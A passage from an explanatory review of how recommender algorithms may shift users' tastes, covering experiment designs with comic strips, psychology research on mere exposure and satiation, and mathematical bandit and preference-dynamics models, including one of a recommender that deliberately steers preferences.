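A better approach is to measure taste separately from the ratings that the algorithm uses. Before the session, every participant would rate the same small set of probe items, perhaps three strips from each genre. Participants would then read 50 comics chosen by an algorithm, rate another set of probes straight afterwards and rate a final set a week later. Because the algorithm would have no access to the probe ratings, a probe rating that was high by chance could not lead to more strips of that genre, and participants would have no reason to adjust their probe ratings to influence what they saw next.

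If people rate the same strips in all three probes, they may like them more because they recognize them or less because they know the joke. New strips each time avoid this but differ in quality. The experimenter can prepare three sets and vary their order across participants, so that each set appears equally often before the session, just after it and a week later. Each probe should also be short, because three sets of 15 strips nearly double the reading in the comics experiment, and reading an even mix of genres just after the session may relieve some of the satiation the experimenter wants to measure.

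A control group shown random genres would provide the baseline for measuring an induced shift, since tiredness would lower its probe ratings too. Liu and colleagues list the lack of a purely random sequence as a limitation of their study. Random sequences also allow a direct test of whether earlier comics matter. With five genres, about ten of the 50 comics would follow another from the same genre by chance, and the experimenter could compare their ratings with those of comics that followed a different genre. The strips within each genre should also be in random order, because otherwise an apparent effect of repetition could be a difference in quality between earlier and later strips.

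A random group sees a more varied mix of comics than a UCB group, and its ratings do not affect which comics it sees. Yoked controls help to separate the effects of these two differences. Each yoked participant receives the exact sequence that an algorithm chose for someone else. For example, UCB includes 30 family strips in Anna's 50 comics because she rates them highly, and Ben then gets the same comics in the same order, whatever ratings he gives. If Ben's liking for family strips changes as much as Anna's, repetition alone may explain the change.

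Yoking also removes the false decline. In the two-genre example, a yoked reader would see a second strip from the genre that someone else happened to rate higher. His own first rating of that genre would average 5, and so would his next. Any systematic decline in a yoked group would therefore need another explanation, such as satiation, boredom or a weaker second strip. One weakness of the design is that Anna gets many family strips partly because she likes them, whereas Ben may not care for them. The two groups could therefore differ because people respond differently to repetition of things they like, even if it makes no difference whether the algorithm uses their own ratings. Recording everyone's tastes beforehand lets the experimenter compare Anna with yoked readers who started with similar tastes.

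### How many participants it would take

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 0.3 points between two groups in how much their liking for one genre changes. The spread across participants in the comics study suggests a standard deviation of about 1.1 for a person's average rating. The calculation also needs the correlation between a person's probe ratings before and after the session, which is assumed here to be 0.7. A person's change then has a standard deviation of

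$$1.1\sqrt{2(1-0.7)}\approx 0.85.$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.85^2}{0.3^2}\approx 127$$

participants, using unrounded values. That is about three times the size of the bandit groups in the comics study. With 40 people per group, the smallest difference that the same test would detect 80% of the time is 0.53 points.

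The required group size depends heavily on the assumptions. If the correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.7, each group would need 212 people. The correlation could easily be that low, because an average of three probe strips is noisier than an average of 50 comics, and the standard deviation might also exceed 1.1. Halving the difference to be detected, to 0.15 points, would quadruple the group size to 507. Comparing final ratings while adjusting statistically for initial ones is more efficient and would require about 108 people per group under the original assumptions. Testing all five genres separately, each at a stricter significance level of 1%, would require 189 per group.

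An experiment with UCB, random and yoked groups would need 127 participants per group, or 381 in total. If a fifth did not return after a week, it would have to start with 477. The comics study recruited 360 people who completed the task, and it paid $7.50 to each person who passed its attention checks. At that rate, 477 participants would cost about $3,600 before platform fees and payment for the additional probes, so an academic group could afford the experiment.

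In a later study, *Using Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits to Dynamically Update Player Models*, Vinogradov and Harrison tested how well a bandit in a text-based game could find out what a player prefers after her preferences have changed. The arms were objects that invited different kinds of action, such as reading or eating, and the bandit received a reward when the player interacted with one. Most of the tests used artificial players. The human players were told to act as if their preferences had shifted, so the experimenters knew the change in advance and the recommendations did not cause it. The study therefore cannot show whether a bandit changes what people prefer.

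## Psychology experiments on repeated exposure

In psychology experiments on repetition, the experimenter rather than an algorithm decides how often each participant sees or hears each item, so the results avoid the false declines that bandit data can produce. Liking rises with repetition in experiments on mere exposure but falls in experiments on satiation. A recommender that keeps returning to one genre could therefore strengthen or weaken a reader's taste for it, depending on the conditions.

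### How much exposure raises liking

The psychologist Robert Zajonc introduced the mere exposure effect in 1968. *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) describes the usual experiment. Participants watch a slideshow of unfamiliar things, such as Chinese characters, in which some appear nine times, some three times and some once. They then rate how much they like each one, and usually give higher ratings to those they saw more often.

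Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis, which combined experiments from the 20 years after Zajonc's paper, found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, which means exposure accounts for about 7% of the variation in liking. In 2017, Montoya and colleagues combined curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises with exposure at first and later falls. According to *Headlines win elections*, a study of invented news media and voting, the effect is reliable at about ten showings and can reverse at 30 or more for some kinds of item. The fixed orders in the comics experiment showed each genre ten times, whereas a bandit could easily show a favourite genre 30 times. If a genre behaves like a single item, which is uncertain, the fixed orders stopped about where exposure increases liking most, and a bandit would continue well past that point.

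Some larger experiments have found much smaller effects. *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, by Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,623 visitors to a research website. In two of them, participants saw one nonsense word more often than another, and in the third they saw invented food brands up to 12 times. On a 9-point scale, they rated the more frequent word 0.13 points higher on average and the more frequent brand 0.09 points higher. These differences varied between people with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a small study would probably have missed them. Most of the gain came from the first two showings. Among participants who remembered which brand they had seen more often, two showings raised liking by 0.19 points over a brand they had never seen, and twelve showings raised it by 0.15 points.

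People may rate a familiar word more highly without liking it more. Familiar words are easier to process, and some psychologists think people mistake this ease for liking when asked for a rating. Van Dessel and colleagues therefore also used indirect tests. In one, participants sorted words with two keys, and their response times showed a slight preference for the word they had seen more often. A second indirect test gave a similar result, but a third, less reliable one found no effect. The evidence leans towards a small but real change in liking.

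Experiments on whether people prefer faces they have seen more often have had conflicting results. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, participants found faces more pleasant the more often they had consciously seen them, by 0.86 standard deviations, but not when the experimenters kept the faces out of awareness. Jason Chow and colleagues found no such effect in four experiments, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. According to *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022), their participants saw 24 faces a varying number of times and, after a break of 5 to 10 minutes, rated 48 faces for how much they would like the person. Participants preferred younger faces, so the ratings were not just noise. People may be reluctant to judge a person by their face, and would probably be less reluctant to judge a cartoon.

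Two experiments from 2026 add little certainty. In *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people the same 40 photographs of buildings twice. The share of photographs that participants called beautiful did not change significantly, although a single repetition is a weak test. In *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies*, 22 people rated the flavour of a legume food 5.00 on a scale from 1 to 10 before a programme of repeated exposure and 6.27 after it. This increase is far larger than the gain for nonsense words, but a before-and-after comparison in a small group cannot separate the effect of exposure from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

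### How much repetition lowers enjoyment

Enjoyment usually falls when people repeat something they already like. Galak and Redden (2018), in *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, group the causes into physical feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's thoughts about what they have consumed. Physical feedback, such as a full stomach, explains little about why people would tire of comics, so the other two are more likely causes.

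In a 1999 experiment by Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman, participants heard 45 seconds of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession, and their enjoyment had clearly dropped after the sixth play. In *Is variety the spice of life?*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011) tested whether pauses and variety affect enjoyment of repeated songs. Their 106 participants each picked three favourites from a list of 21 songs. Some heard their top choice nine times, while others heard a random mix of all three. The songs played either back to back or with one-minute pauses between them. Afterwards, participants rated the whole experience from 1 to 9.

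| | Favourite song nine times | Mix of three songs |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4.65 | 7.44 |
| One-minute pause | 6.21 | 4.33 |

People enjoyed the mix 2.8 points more than the single song when there were no pauses, but preferred the single song by 1.9 points when there were. They also rated each play on a 101-point scale. For the single song, the average slope was −3.00 per play without pauses and −0.58 with them, and the latter did not differ significantly from zero. Galak and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but a standardized slope with one predictor cannot go below −1, so they are presumably points on the scale. If so, enjoyment of the single song without pauses fell by about 24 points between the first play and the ninth.

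Recovery from satiation explains why pauses helped the single song, but not why they lowered the score for the mix by more than 3 points. Annoyance at waiting does not seem to explain the drop either, because it should also have affected the people who heard one song. Only 20 people heard the single song without pauses, so the exact figures are less certain than the general finding that a pause slows the decline.

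An average decline also hides differences between people. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes people by whether their enjoyment stays flat, falls steadily, or drops quickly. One reader might therefore enjoy ten family strips in a row while another tires after three.

People may enjoy repeating longer and richer experiences more than they expect to. In seven studies with 3,356 participants, O'Brien (2019) compared people's predictions of how much they would enjoy repeating a museum exhibit, film or video game with the enjoyment of those who did repeat it. The people who repeated the activity enjoyed it more than others had predicted, even when their enjoyment fell. Asking users whether they would tire of a genre is therefore a poor way to measure whether they do.

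### Recovery after a break

Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, describes an experiment in which people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks without liking it less. Any satiation evidently wore off in the week between meals.

Recovery within a single session can be slow. In *The time course of sensory specific satiety*, the largest drop in a food's pleasantness came two minutes after people ate it. Over the next hour, the taste and texture of the best-liked food, cheese on a cracker, became somewhat more pleasant again. A comics reader might likewise still be tired of family strips at the end of a half-hour session, 20 minutes after reading the last one.

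Satiation can also last much longer than a week. Redden reports that people who heard the chorus of a favourite song 20 times seemed to have recovered little after three weeks. In the follow-up design discussed earlier, readers rate new strips a week after the session. If their liking for a genre is still low then, the cause may be slow recovery rather than a lasting change in taste. A second follow-up after two or three months would help to tell these apart.

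Recovery from satiation depends on more than time. Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009), in *Variety Amnesia*, found that people recovered when they recalled the other things they had consumed, which they seldom did unprompted. For example, a reader who is tired of office strips may enjoy the next one more if the experimenter first asks which other comics she has read lately. A follow-up survey that begins by asking participants what they have read could therefore reduce the satiation it is meant to measure.

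### What variety does

A mix of items slows satiation when people consume them without pauses, but people misjudge how much variety they need. In a second experiment by Galak and colleagues, 70 students built a ten-piece playlist from a library of nine classical pieces, with repeats allowed. With two-minute pauses between pieces, students who chose everything in advance picked 7.25 different pieces on average. Those who chose one piece at a time picked 5.77 and enjoyed the session more (1.71 versus 0.06 on a scale from −4 to 4). Without pauses, the two groups chose similar amounts of variety and enjoyed the music about equally.

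Enjoyment also depends on how a session is divided. Kim (2023), in *Multi-Unit Consumption Structure and Its Influence on Hedonic Decline*, kept the total amount constant and varied the size of successive portions. Enjoyment fell less when portions got smaller than when they got larger. A session with shrinking portions might start with a three-photo social media post and end with a single-photo post. Kim attributes the effect to people's sense of how much they have consumed. Models that predict satiation only from the number of exposures would not capture this difference.

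### What decides whether liking rises or falls

The effect of repeated exposure depends partly on how much people like something at first. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell odours in sessions spread over time. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant, but unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change. Zajonc, Markus and Wilson, in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, found that repeated exposure could also increase liking for things people disliked at first, unless every exposure came with something unpleasant.

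If the odour results carry over to comics, a bandit is poorly suited to producing a mere exposure effect, because it mostly repeats favourites, for which liking could increase least, and shows few strips from the neutral or mildly pleasant genres, for which it could increase more.

How familiar something is at the start probably matters for a similar reason. Redden describes people who ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week. They expected to like it less, but they came to like it more. The participants in the song experiments, by contrast, started with favourite songs and enjoyed them less with repetition.

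Liking should take longer to decline for more complex things. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a two-factor account in which people first enjoy learning about something new, then get bored once they know it. They learn simple things faster, so they get bored sooner. People have little left to learn about a nonsense word after seeing it twice, but a comic series has characters, running jokes and a drawing style to discover. Liking for a series could therefore keep rising for longer than liking for the words and brands in the large experiments.

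Attention can strengthen both the increase in liking from repeated exposure and the satiation that reduces it. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* found in six experiments that liking increased more when people mentally rehearsed the letters, words or abstract images they saw. Redden lists attention to what one is consuming among the things that speed up satiation. In experiments with music, participants who listened attentively liked the most realistic music best after a moderate number of hearings and less after many. This rise and fall was flatter or absent with less realistic material.

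The timing of ratings may also matter. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that mere exposure experiments usually show everything first and ask for ratings later, whereas fatigue studies ask for a judgement each time. The comics experiment was closer to the fatigue studies because participants rated every strip, so its results may not apply to someone who listens to a playlist without rating anything.

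Finally, the effect of repeated exposure depends on how often people see other items. Mrkva and Van Boven compared earlier experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, average liking for these characters was 0.77 when others in the slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. Other differences between the experiments could explain this pattern, so Mrkva and Van Boven also varied relative and absolute exposure separately. People liked an item more when they saw it more often than other items, but the absolute number of showings had no significant effect. This suggests that a genre's share of a feed may matter more than the number of its strips a reader sees.

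### From one item to a whole genre

Recommenders mostly repeat categories rather than individual items. A reader who gets 30 family comic strips usually sees 30 different ones, so experiments that repeat one song or word apply to her only if the effect of repetition extends to similar items.

Gordon and Holyoak (1983), in *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect*, repeatedly showed participants letter strings that followed a complex set of rules. Participants came to like those strings more, and also new strings that followed the same rules. In a second experiment, liking also spread to unseen items that resembled the familiar ones in abstract ways. This is the closest parallel to liking a new strip because it resembles earlier strips in the series. But people rarely read letter strings for pleasure, and these strings had no meaning to participants beforehand.

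Van Dessel and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, exposure to words in a Japanese writing system changed how people evaluated the writing system as a whole. In the other, exposure to Chinese characters affected how people evaluated made-up words. The made-up words had no obvious connection to the characters, so repetition may have just put people in a better mood. To show that liking has spread from repeated items to their genre, an experimenter needs to test new items from that genre and from others. If seeing office comic strips repeatedly raises a reader's ratings of new office strips and new gag strips equally, the reader has not acquired a particular taste for office strips.

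Satiation also spreads to similar items. In a standard food experiment, participants taste and rate several foods, eat one of them until they want to stop, and then rate them all again. Liking falls most for the food they ate, but Redden reports that it also falls more for foods with the same flavour, texture, shape or smell than for other foods. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* reports that eating a savoury food makes other savoury foods in general less appealing relative to sweet ones. Shared nutrients have only a weak effect, so the similarities people can taste or feel matter most.

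How people classify items can also affect how quickly they tire of them. In an experiment that Redden describes, everyone ate the same assortment of jellybeans, but some people saw each flavour named, such as cherry, while others saw only "jellybean". Those who saw the flavours tired of the jellybeans more slowly. An experimenter could test this with comics by labelling the same ten strips either "family comics" or by topic, such as a birthday or a broken washing machine. If ratings fell faster under the general label, some of the satiation would come from how the recommender presents its choices.

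The food experiments measure satiation within one sitting, and the letter-string experiments use material with no prior appeal. Neither measures a lasting change in taste for a genre of real comics, songs or articles.

### Blocks and rotation in the comics experiment

Participants spent roughly 36 seconds on each strip. In the rotating order, four strips from other genres separated two strips from the same genre, a gap of nearly two and a half minutes. In the block order, the next strip from the same genre followed immediately. Based on the song experiments, ratings should therefore be lower in the block order. The average totals are consistent with this, since participants with the block order gave 0.3 points less per strip, but the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the totals are weak evidence.

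The difference is also far smaller than the 2.8 points between one repeated song and a mix. This is unsurprising because every comic strip was new and both groups read the same strips in different orders, whereas the groups in the song experiment heard different songs.

Mere exposure research also predicts lower ratings when strips from one genre appear in a block than when genres rotate. According to Mrkva and Van Boven, Bornstein found a moderate effect when a presentation mixed different items and no significant effect when it repeated only one. Blocks could therefore get lower ratings because readers tire of a genre faster, or because a mixed order increases liking more. The average difference between the two orders cannot separate these explanations. A third group that read each strip early in an otherwise unrelated sequence would help. If readers in the block order rated later strips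 lower than this group did, satiation would be the better explanation. If readers in the rotating order rated them higher than this group did, that would point to mere exposure.

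## Models and simulations of tastes that respond to recommendations

Repetition raises liking in some experiments and lowers it in others. Researchers who model recommenders usually choose one of these effects, write it as an equation, and calculate how a recommender would affect a person whose tastes followed that equation. The result applies to real people only if they behave as the equation assumes. Two plausible equations can give opposite forecasts for the same recommender and person, so researchers need to test each model against measurements of people that could prove it wrong.

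### Bandits whose rewards change with use

In a rotting bandit, every showing of a genre lowers its reward for good. If $N_{k,t}$ is the number of strips from genre $k$ that the reader has seen before round $t$, her expected rating is

$$\mu_{k,t}=f_k(N_{k,t}),\qquad f_k\ \text{decreasing}.$$

Suppose she would rate successive family strips 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, and successive gag strips 6.5, 6, 5.5 and so on. If the algorithm is given these figures, the best policy is the greedy one of always showing the genre with the highest next rating. Over five rounds, this yields ratings of 8, 7, 6.5, 6 and 6, a total of 33.5, while showing five family strips yields 30. No other sequence does better, because these are the five highest ratings available. An algorithm that has to learn the figures should give recent ratings more weight than older ones.

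A recharging bandit has the opposite kind of memory. The expected rating depends only on $d_{k,t}$, the number of rounds since the reader last saw the genre, and it rises with the wait:

$$\mu_{k,t}=g_k(d_{k,t}),\qquad g_k\ \text{increasing}.$$

Here the greedy policy can return to a genre too soon. Suppose a family strip is worth 3 points right after another family strip, 6 after one gag strip, 8 after two and 8.5 after three or more, while a gag strip is always worth 5.5. The greedy policy shows a family strip after every gag strip, because 6 beats 5.5, and earns an average of 5.75 points per round. Showing two gag strips between family strips earns 6.33. A third would lower the average to 6.25, so the best policy is a schedule with the right gap for each genre.

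Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, combine decline and recovery. They give each genre a hidden satiation level $S_k(t)$ that rises when the reader sees the genre and fades when she does not:

$$S_k(t+1)=\gamma_k\,\bigl[S_k(t)+x_k(t)\bigr]+\text{noise},\qquad \mu_{k,t}=b_k-\lambda_k S_k(t).$$

The term $x_k(t)$ is 1 if she sees the genre in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. The retention factor $\gamma_k$ is the share of satiation that survives each round, $\lambda_k$ is the number of points by which each unit of satiation lowers her rating, and $b_k$ is her rating when satiation is zero. Satiation stays at zero until she first sees the genre. With $b=8$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\lambda=4$ and no noise, consecutive family strips receive ratings of 8, 6, 5 and 4.5 points, and the ratings level off at 4.

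The best policy now has to plan ahead. Suppose there are three rounds left, the reader is fresh, and her first gag strip would be worth 5. The greedy policy shows two family strips for 8 and 6 points, then a strip from either genre for 5, for a total of 19. Showing family, gag and family earns 8 + 5 + 7 = 20, because the family genre has had a round to recover. Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal in the special case where there is no noise and all genres have the same base rating, retention and sensitivity. The policy then shows the genres in strict rotation, so one of the two fixed orders in the comics experiment would have been the best sequence for such a reader.

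When genres differ, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the session, so the algorithm plans only a limited number of rounds at a time. If it does not know the parameters, it first shows each genre repeatedly to estimate how satiation builds up and fades, and then plans. To learn how quickly a reader tires of family strips, the algorithm has to show her enough of them to tire her, a drawback that standard bandit theory does not capture.

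An experimenter could tell the three rules apart by varying how many family strips people read in a row and how many other strips they read before the next family strip. The table gives the expected rating of that next family strip. The rotting figures assume a loss of 0.3 points per strip, and the recharging figures match the rebounding ones after a single strip.

| Rule | Family strips in a row | No break | One other strip | Three other strips |
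|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotting | 1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Rotting | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Recharging | 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.75 |
| Recharging | 10 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.75 |
| Rebounding | 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.75 |
| Rebounding | 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Pure rotting is wrong if a break raises ratings, and pure recharging is wrong if ratings after the same break are lower following ten strips than following one. The rebounding rule is wrong if ratings stay low after a long break or rise above their starting level. People who ate the same meal once a week did not come to like it less, which is evidence against rotting as a general rule. A rebounding model can fit both this result and the finding that people were still tired of favourite songs after three weeks, but only with very different retention factors. Researchers therefore need to measure retention for comics before they can use the model to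 make useful predictions about them.

### Tastes as points that move

In these bandit models, showing a reader a family strip doesn't change how much she likes office strips. To let recommendations change her taste as a whole, researchers represent it as a preference vector, a list with one number for each attribute an item can have. Each item has a vector too, and its predicted rating is the inner product of the two vectors, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For example, if the first number stands for jokes and the second for politics, a reader with the preference vector (0.8, 0.2) would rate a purely humorous strip, (1, 0), at 0.8 and a purely political one, (0, 1), at 0.2. These ratings are on an abstract scale with no fixed relation to the 9-point scale in the comics experiment.

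Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turn three psychological effects into rules for moving this vector. Their rule for mere exposure is

$$\text{new}=\text{old}+\gamma\,(\text{item}-\text{old}).$$

Each exposure moves the reader a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the item. With $\gamma=0.1$, the value in several of their simulations, three political strips in a row have this effect:

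$$\begin{aligned}(0.8,\,0.2)+0.1\,[(0,1)-(0.8,\,0.2)]&=(0.72,\,0.28)\\(0.72,\,0.28)+0.1\,[(0,1)-(0.72,\,0.28)]&=(0.648,\,0.352)\\(0.648,\,0.352)+0.1\,[(0,1)-(0.648,\,0.352)]&\approx(0.583,\,0.417).\end{aligned}$$

Her rating of a political strip has risen from 0.2 to about 0.42. Her rating of a humorous strip has dropped from 0.8 to 0.58, although she has not seen one, because as her taste for politics grows, her taste for humour shrinks. After the fifth political strip she prefers politics, and after 50 only half a per cent of her original taste is left.

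Nobody has seen readers' tastes change that fast. The speed comes from $\gamma$, which Curmei and colleagues chose without fitting it to data. One experiment they cite shows how much $\gamma$ could vary. People saw pictures of invented products, and each additional exposure to a product's shape raised its attractiveness rating by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity.

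The form of the rule is easier to test than its rate. Under the rule, each exposure closes a fixed fraction of the gap between a reader and an item, so the items she likes least should gain most. But in the odour experiment described earlier, neutral and mildly pleasant smells gained, while unpleasant ones did not. To test the rule with comics, researchers would show people randomly chosen genres and compare their ratings of new strips before and after. They would also need a control group that saw other genres, because low first ratings tend to rise through regression to the mean, which would look like the predicted pattern.

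The rule for operant conditioning, in which good or bad outcomes strengthen or weaken a behaviour, depends on surprise:

$$\text{new}=\text{old}+\gamma\,|s|\,\bigl(\operatorname{sgn}(s)\cdot\text{item}-\text{old}\bigr).$$

The surprise $s$ is positive if the reader rates the item above a weighted average of her earlier ratings and negative if she rates it below. (The printed formula for $s$ has the opposite sign, but the meaning is clear from the text.) The same reader rates the same political strip 0.2. If her earlier ratings averaged 0, the strip is a pleasant surprise, and her liking for politics rises from 0.2 to about 0.216. If they averaged 0.5, the strip is a disappointment, and her liking falls to about 0.165. An experimenter could test this by showing two groups the same strip, one after a run of poor strips and the other after a run of excellent ones, and measuring their liking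 for the genre the next day, because an immediate difference in ratings could just mean that people judge a strip by comparison with the last few.

Hedonic adaptation is a return to a baseline after a change. In the corresponding rule, the reader drifts back towards a fixed vector whatever she sees:

$$\text{new}=\text{old}+\gamma\,(\text{baseline}-\text{old}).$$

Adaptation pulls a reader's taste back toward its baseline, which limits how far a recommender can move it through mere exposure. In one simulation, mere exposure has a rate of 0.1 and adaptation a rate of 0.01. If a reader saw the same political comic strip repeatedly, her taste would settle ten elevenths of the way from its baseline to the strip. If the strips then stopped and adaptation continued at 1% per round, half of the change would disappear in 69 rounds. The length of a round without recommendations is undefined in the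 model, so 69 rounds could be an hour or a year. Follow-ups after a day, a week and two months would show how quickly taste returns. If it had not begun to return after two months, adaptation would be too slow to matter for most purposes.

Curmei and colleagues simulated these rules with several recommenders. With a greedy recommender, which shows the item with the highest predicted rating, mere exposure makes the user's interest settle on one item and stay there. Under operant conditioning, her interest grows until the item no longer exceeds her expectations, then falls almost to zero. Later it grows again in another direction. They know of no psychology experiment that has found such cycles, and they did not test any of the rules on real users' data. A platform could look for the cycles in users' ratings of randomly chosen items, because changes in what the recommender shows would not distort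 those ratings.

### Liking that feeds on itself

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards what they like and away from what they dislike, which researchers call biased assimilation. If $p_t$ is the user's preference vector and $q_t$ the item, the rule is

$$\tilde p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta\,(p_t^{\top}q_t)\,q_t,\qquad p_{t+1}=\frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\lVert\tilde p_{t+1}\rVert}.$$

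The inner product $p_t^{\top}q_t$ is her affinity for the item. The first step adds a small multiple of the item's vector to hers if the affinity is positive and subtracts one if it is negative. The second step resets her vector's length to 1, so the update changes only its direction. Item vectors also have length 1, so affinities range from −1 to 1.

If a recommender shows the same item every time, her affinity $c_t$ after $t$ rounds follows from

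$$\frac{1}{c_t^{2}}-1=(1+\eta)^{-2t}\left(\frac{1}{c_0^{2}}-1\right),$$

and it keeps its original sign. Suppose $\eta=0.1$ and one reader starts with a slight liking for office strips, at 0.2. Her affinity rises to 0.47 after ten strips, 0.81 after twenty and 0.999 after fifty. Another reader starts with a slight dislike, at −0.2, and ends up at −0.999. Curmei and colleagues' mere-exposure rule would instead turn both into fans. At the same rate of 0.1, the reader who starts at −0.2 would be at 0.85 after twenty strips, compared with −0.81 under biased assimilation.

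This disagreement is the easiest to settle with human participants. The experimenter would find a genre that each participant mildly dislikes, randomly assign half of the participants to read twenty strips from their genre, and ask everyone to rate new strips from it a week later. Higher ratings from those who read the strips than from those who didn't would support mere exposure, and lower ratings would support biased assimilation. Ratings at the end of the reading session would be a poor test because satiation also lowers them. Genres that people mildly like are less informative because both rules predict that ratings will rise.

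Biased assimilation makes a recommender's usual task almost trivial, because it only has to find an item for which the user has a positive affinity and then repeat it. For the reader who starts at 0.2, the total shortfall from a perfect affinity of 1 levels off at about 12. Dean and Morgenstern give a simple version of this algorithm in a conference poster. It shows one item for a while, adds up the noisy responses, and then commits to that item if the sum is positive or to its opposite if the sum is negative. The algorithm has very low regret because it moves the user's tastes toward the item it repeats, but it learns almost nothing about what she originally wanted.

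If a recommender does this for each user separately, users with varied tastes can converge on a few of the available items. Under this rule, showing everyone the same items also polarizes people, but towards two opposite poles.

A suitable random mix can prevent the collapse. Suppose the first number in a vector now stands for humour and the second for political leaning, with liberal positive and conservative negative. A reader at (1, 0) likes jokes and has no political leaning. The recommender has funny liberal strips at (0.8, 0.6) and funny conservative strips at (0.8, −0.6), and her affinity for both is 0.8. With $\eta=0.1$ and before the length is reset, a liberal strip moves her to (1.064, 0.048) and a conservative one to (1.064, −0.048). If a coin flip decides which she sees, her average position is (1.064, 0), which points in her original direction. If she has already drifted slightly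 to one side politically, an average round reduces the drift by about 2.6%, because both kinds of strip reinforce her liking for jokes more than her political leaning.

The general result requires items varied enough to balance around the user's initial taste, which is impossible if all the funny strips are liberal. The recommender must also be given that taste or estimate it from her responses, although every item it shows to estimate her taste changes it a little. Dean and Morgenstern show that if the step size $\eta$ shrinks roughly as one over the number of rounds, the total deviation from the initial preferences grows only logarithmically.

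The reader in the example would keep rating her mixed strips 0.8, but her ratings would rise towards 1 if she saw only liberal strips. An algorithm that maximizes ratings would therefore tend to avoid the mix, even though the mix keeps her tastes stable. An experiment could test whether mixing protects tastes in practice by comparing people who read only liberal strips, people who read a balanced mix, and people who read no political strips. If the mix worked as the model predicts, the last two groups would have similar political tastes afterwards.

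### Exploration and differences between people

Randomness has a very different effect in the model of Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*. Their recommender is a bandit that treats the user's preferences as fixed and estimates them from her ratings. It picks item $k$, with vector $w_k$, with probability proportional to

$$\exp(a\,w_k^{\top}\theta),$$

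where $\theta$ is its current estimate. With $a=0$ it picks at random, and with a large $a$ it nearly always picks the item with the highest predicted rating. The user follows the mere-exposure rule, except that each step is smaller than the last, on the grounds that early experiences shape people's tastes most.

In one example there are three items, at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and three users with different initial tastes. With $a=7$ all three users end up with the same taste, but with $a=8$ they end up with different tastes that depend on where they started. More generally, there is only one possible end state if $a$ is small enough, while a large $a$, meaning strong exploitation, can produce several. If the recommender picks entirely at random, every user's taste drifts to the average of all items, here about (0.57, 0.57), wherever it started.

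Under this rule, exploration makes people more alike, and exploitation keeps them different by drawing each person towards a particular item. Under biased assimilation, a suitable random mix of recommendations leaves each person's taste unchanged. A designer who wants to avoid changing users' tastes therefore needs to know how people respond to recommendations before deciding whether to add randomness.

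The result also complicates the use of random recommendations as a baseline for induced preference shift. Suppose a recommender keeps a reader's love of gag strips unchanged, while random strips would have moved her taste towards the average of all genres. Measured against the random baseline, the recommender has induced a shift, even though her taste has not changed. An experiment should therefore include a group that reads no comics between the first and last probes.

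In every end state of the model, the bandit's estimate matches the user's preferences. Accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that a recommender has left people's tastes unchanged, since it can also become accurate by helping to create the tastes it predicts. In a version with many users and a shared estimate, frequent users tend to influence the preferences of less frequent users.

An experimenter could test the link between exploration and variety by randomly assigning people to recommenders that explore different amounts, then comparing how much tastes vary *between* people before and afterwards. Average ratings might not show the effect at all, because opposite shifts cancel out.

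### Recommenders that shape taste on purpose

In the models described so far, recommenders change tastes as a side effect. In *Influencing Bandits*, Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir (2024) study a recommender whose goal is to make as many people as possible prefer a particular option. There are two types of user, each with a different favourite, and the recommender is given each user's type. The population is modelled as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each type, and the share of each colour sets the chance that the next user is of that type. When a user likes the option she is shown, the urn gains a ball for the type that favours it. When she dislikes it, the urn gains a ball for the other type. Because the number of balls keeps growing, each response has less influence than the one before.

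Let $b_{ij}$ be the probability that a user of type $i$ likes option $j$, and suppose the recommender wants more users of type 1. Showing option 1 to a type 1 user adds a ball of the desired colour with probability $b_{11}$. Showing her option 2 does so with probability $1-b_{12}$, since she has to dislike it. The best policy is therefore to show her option 1 only if

$$b_{11}+b_{12}>1.$$

The same comparison for type 2 users uses $b_{21}+b_{22}$.

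In this model, a publisher that wants more fans of office strips can do better by showing everyone gag strips. Suppose office fans like 40% of office strips and 20% of gag strips, and gag fans like 40% of gag strips and 20% of office strips. The share of office fans settles at 25% if the publisher shows everyone office strips. It settles at 75% if the publisher shows everyone gag strips, because both groups dislike most gag strips and each dislike creates an office fan. Showing everyone office strips would be the better policy if the strips were more popular, with each group liking 80% of its preferred type and 40% of the other.

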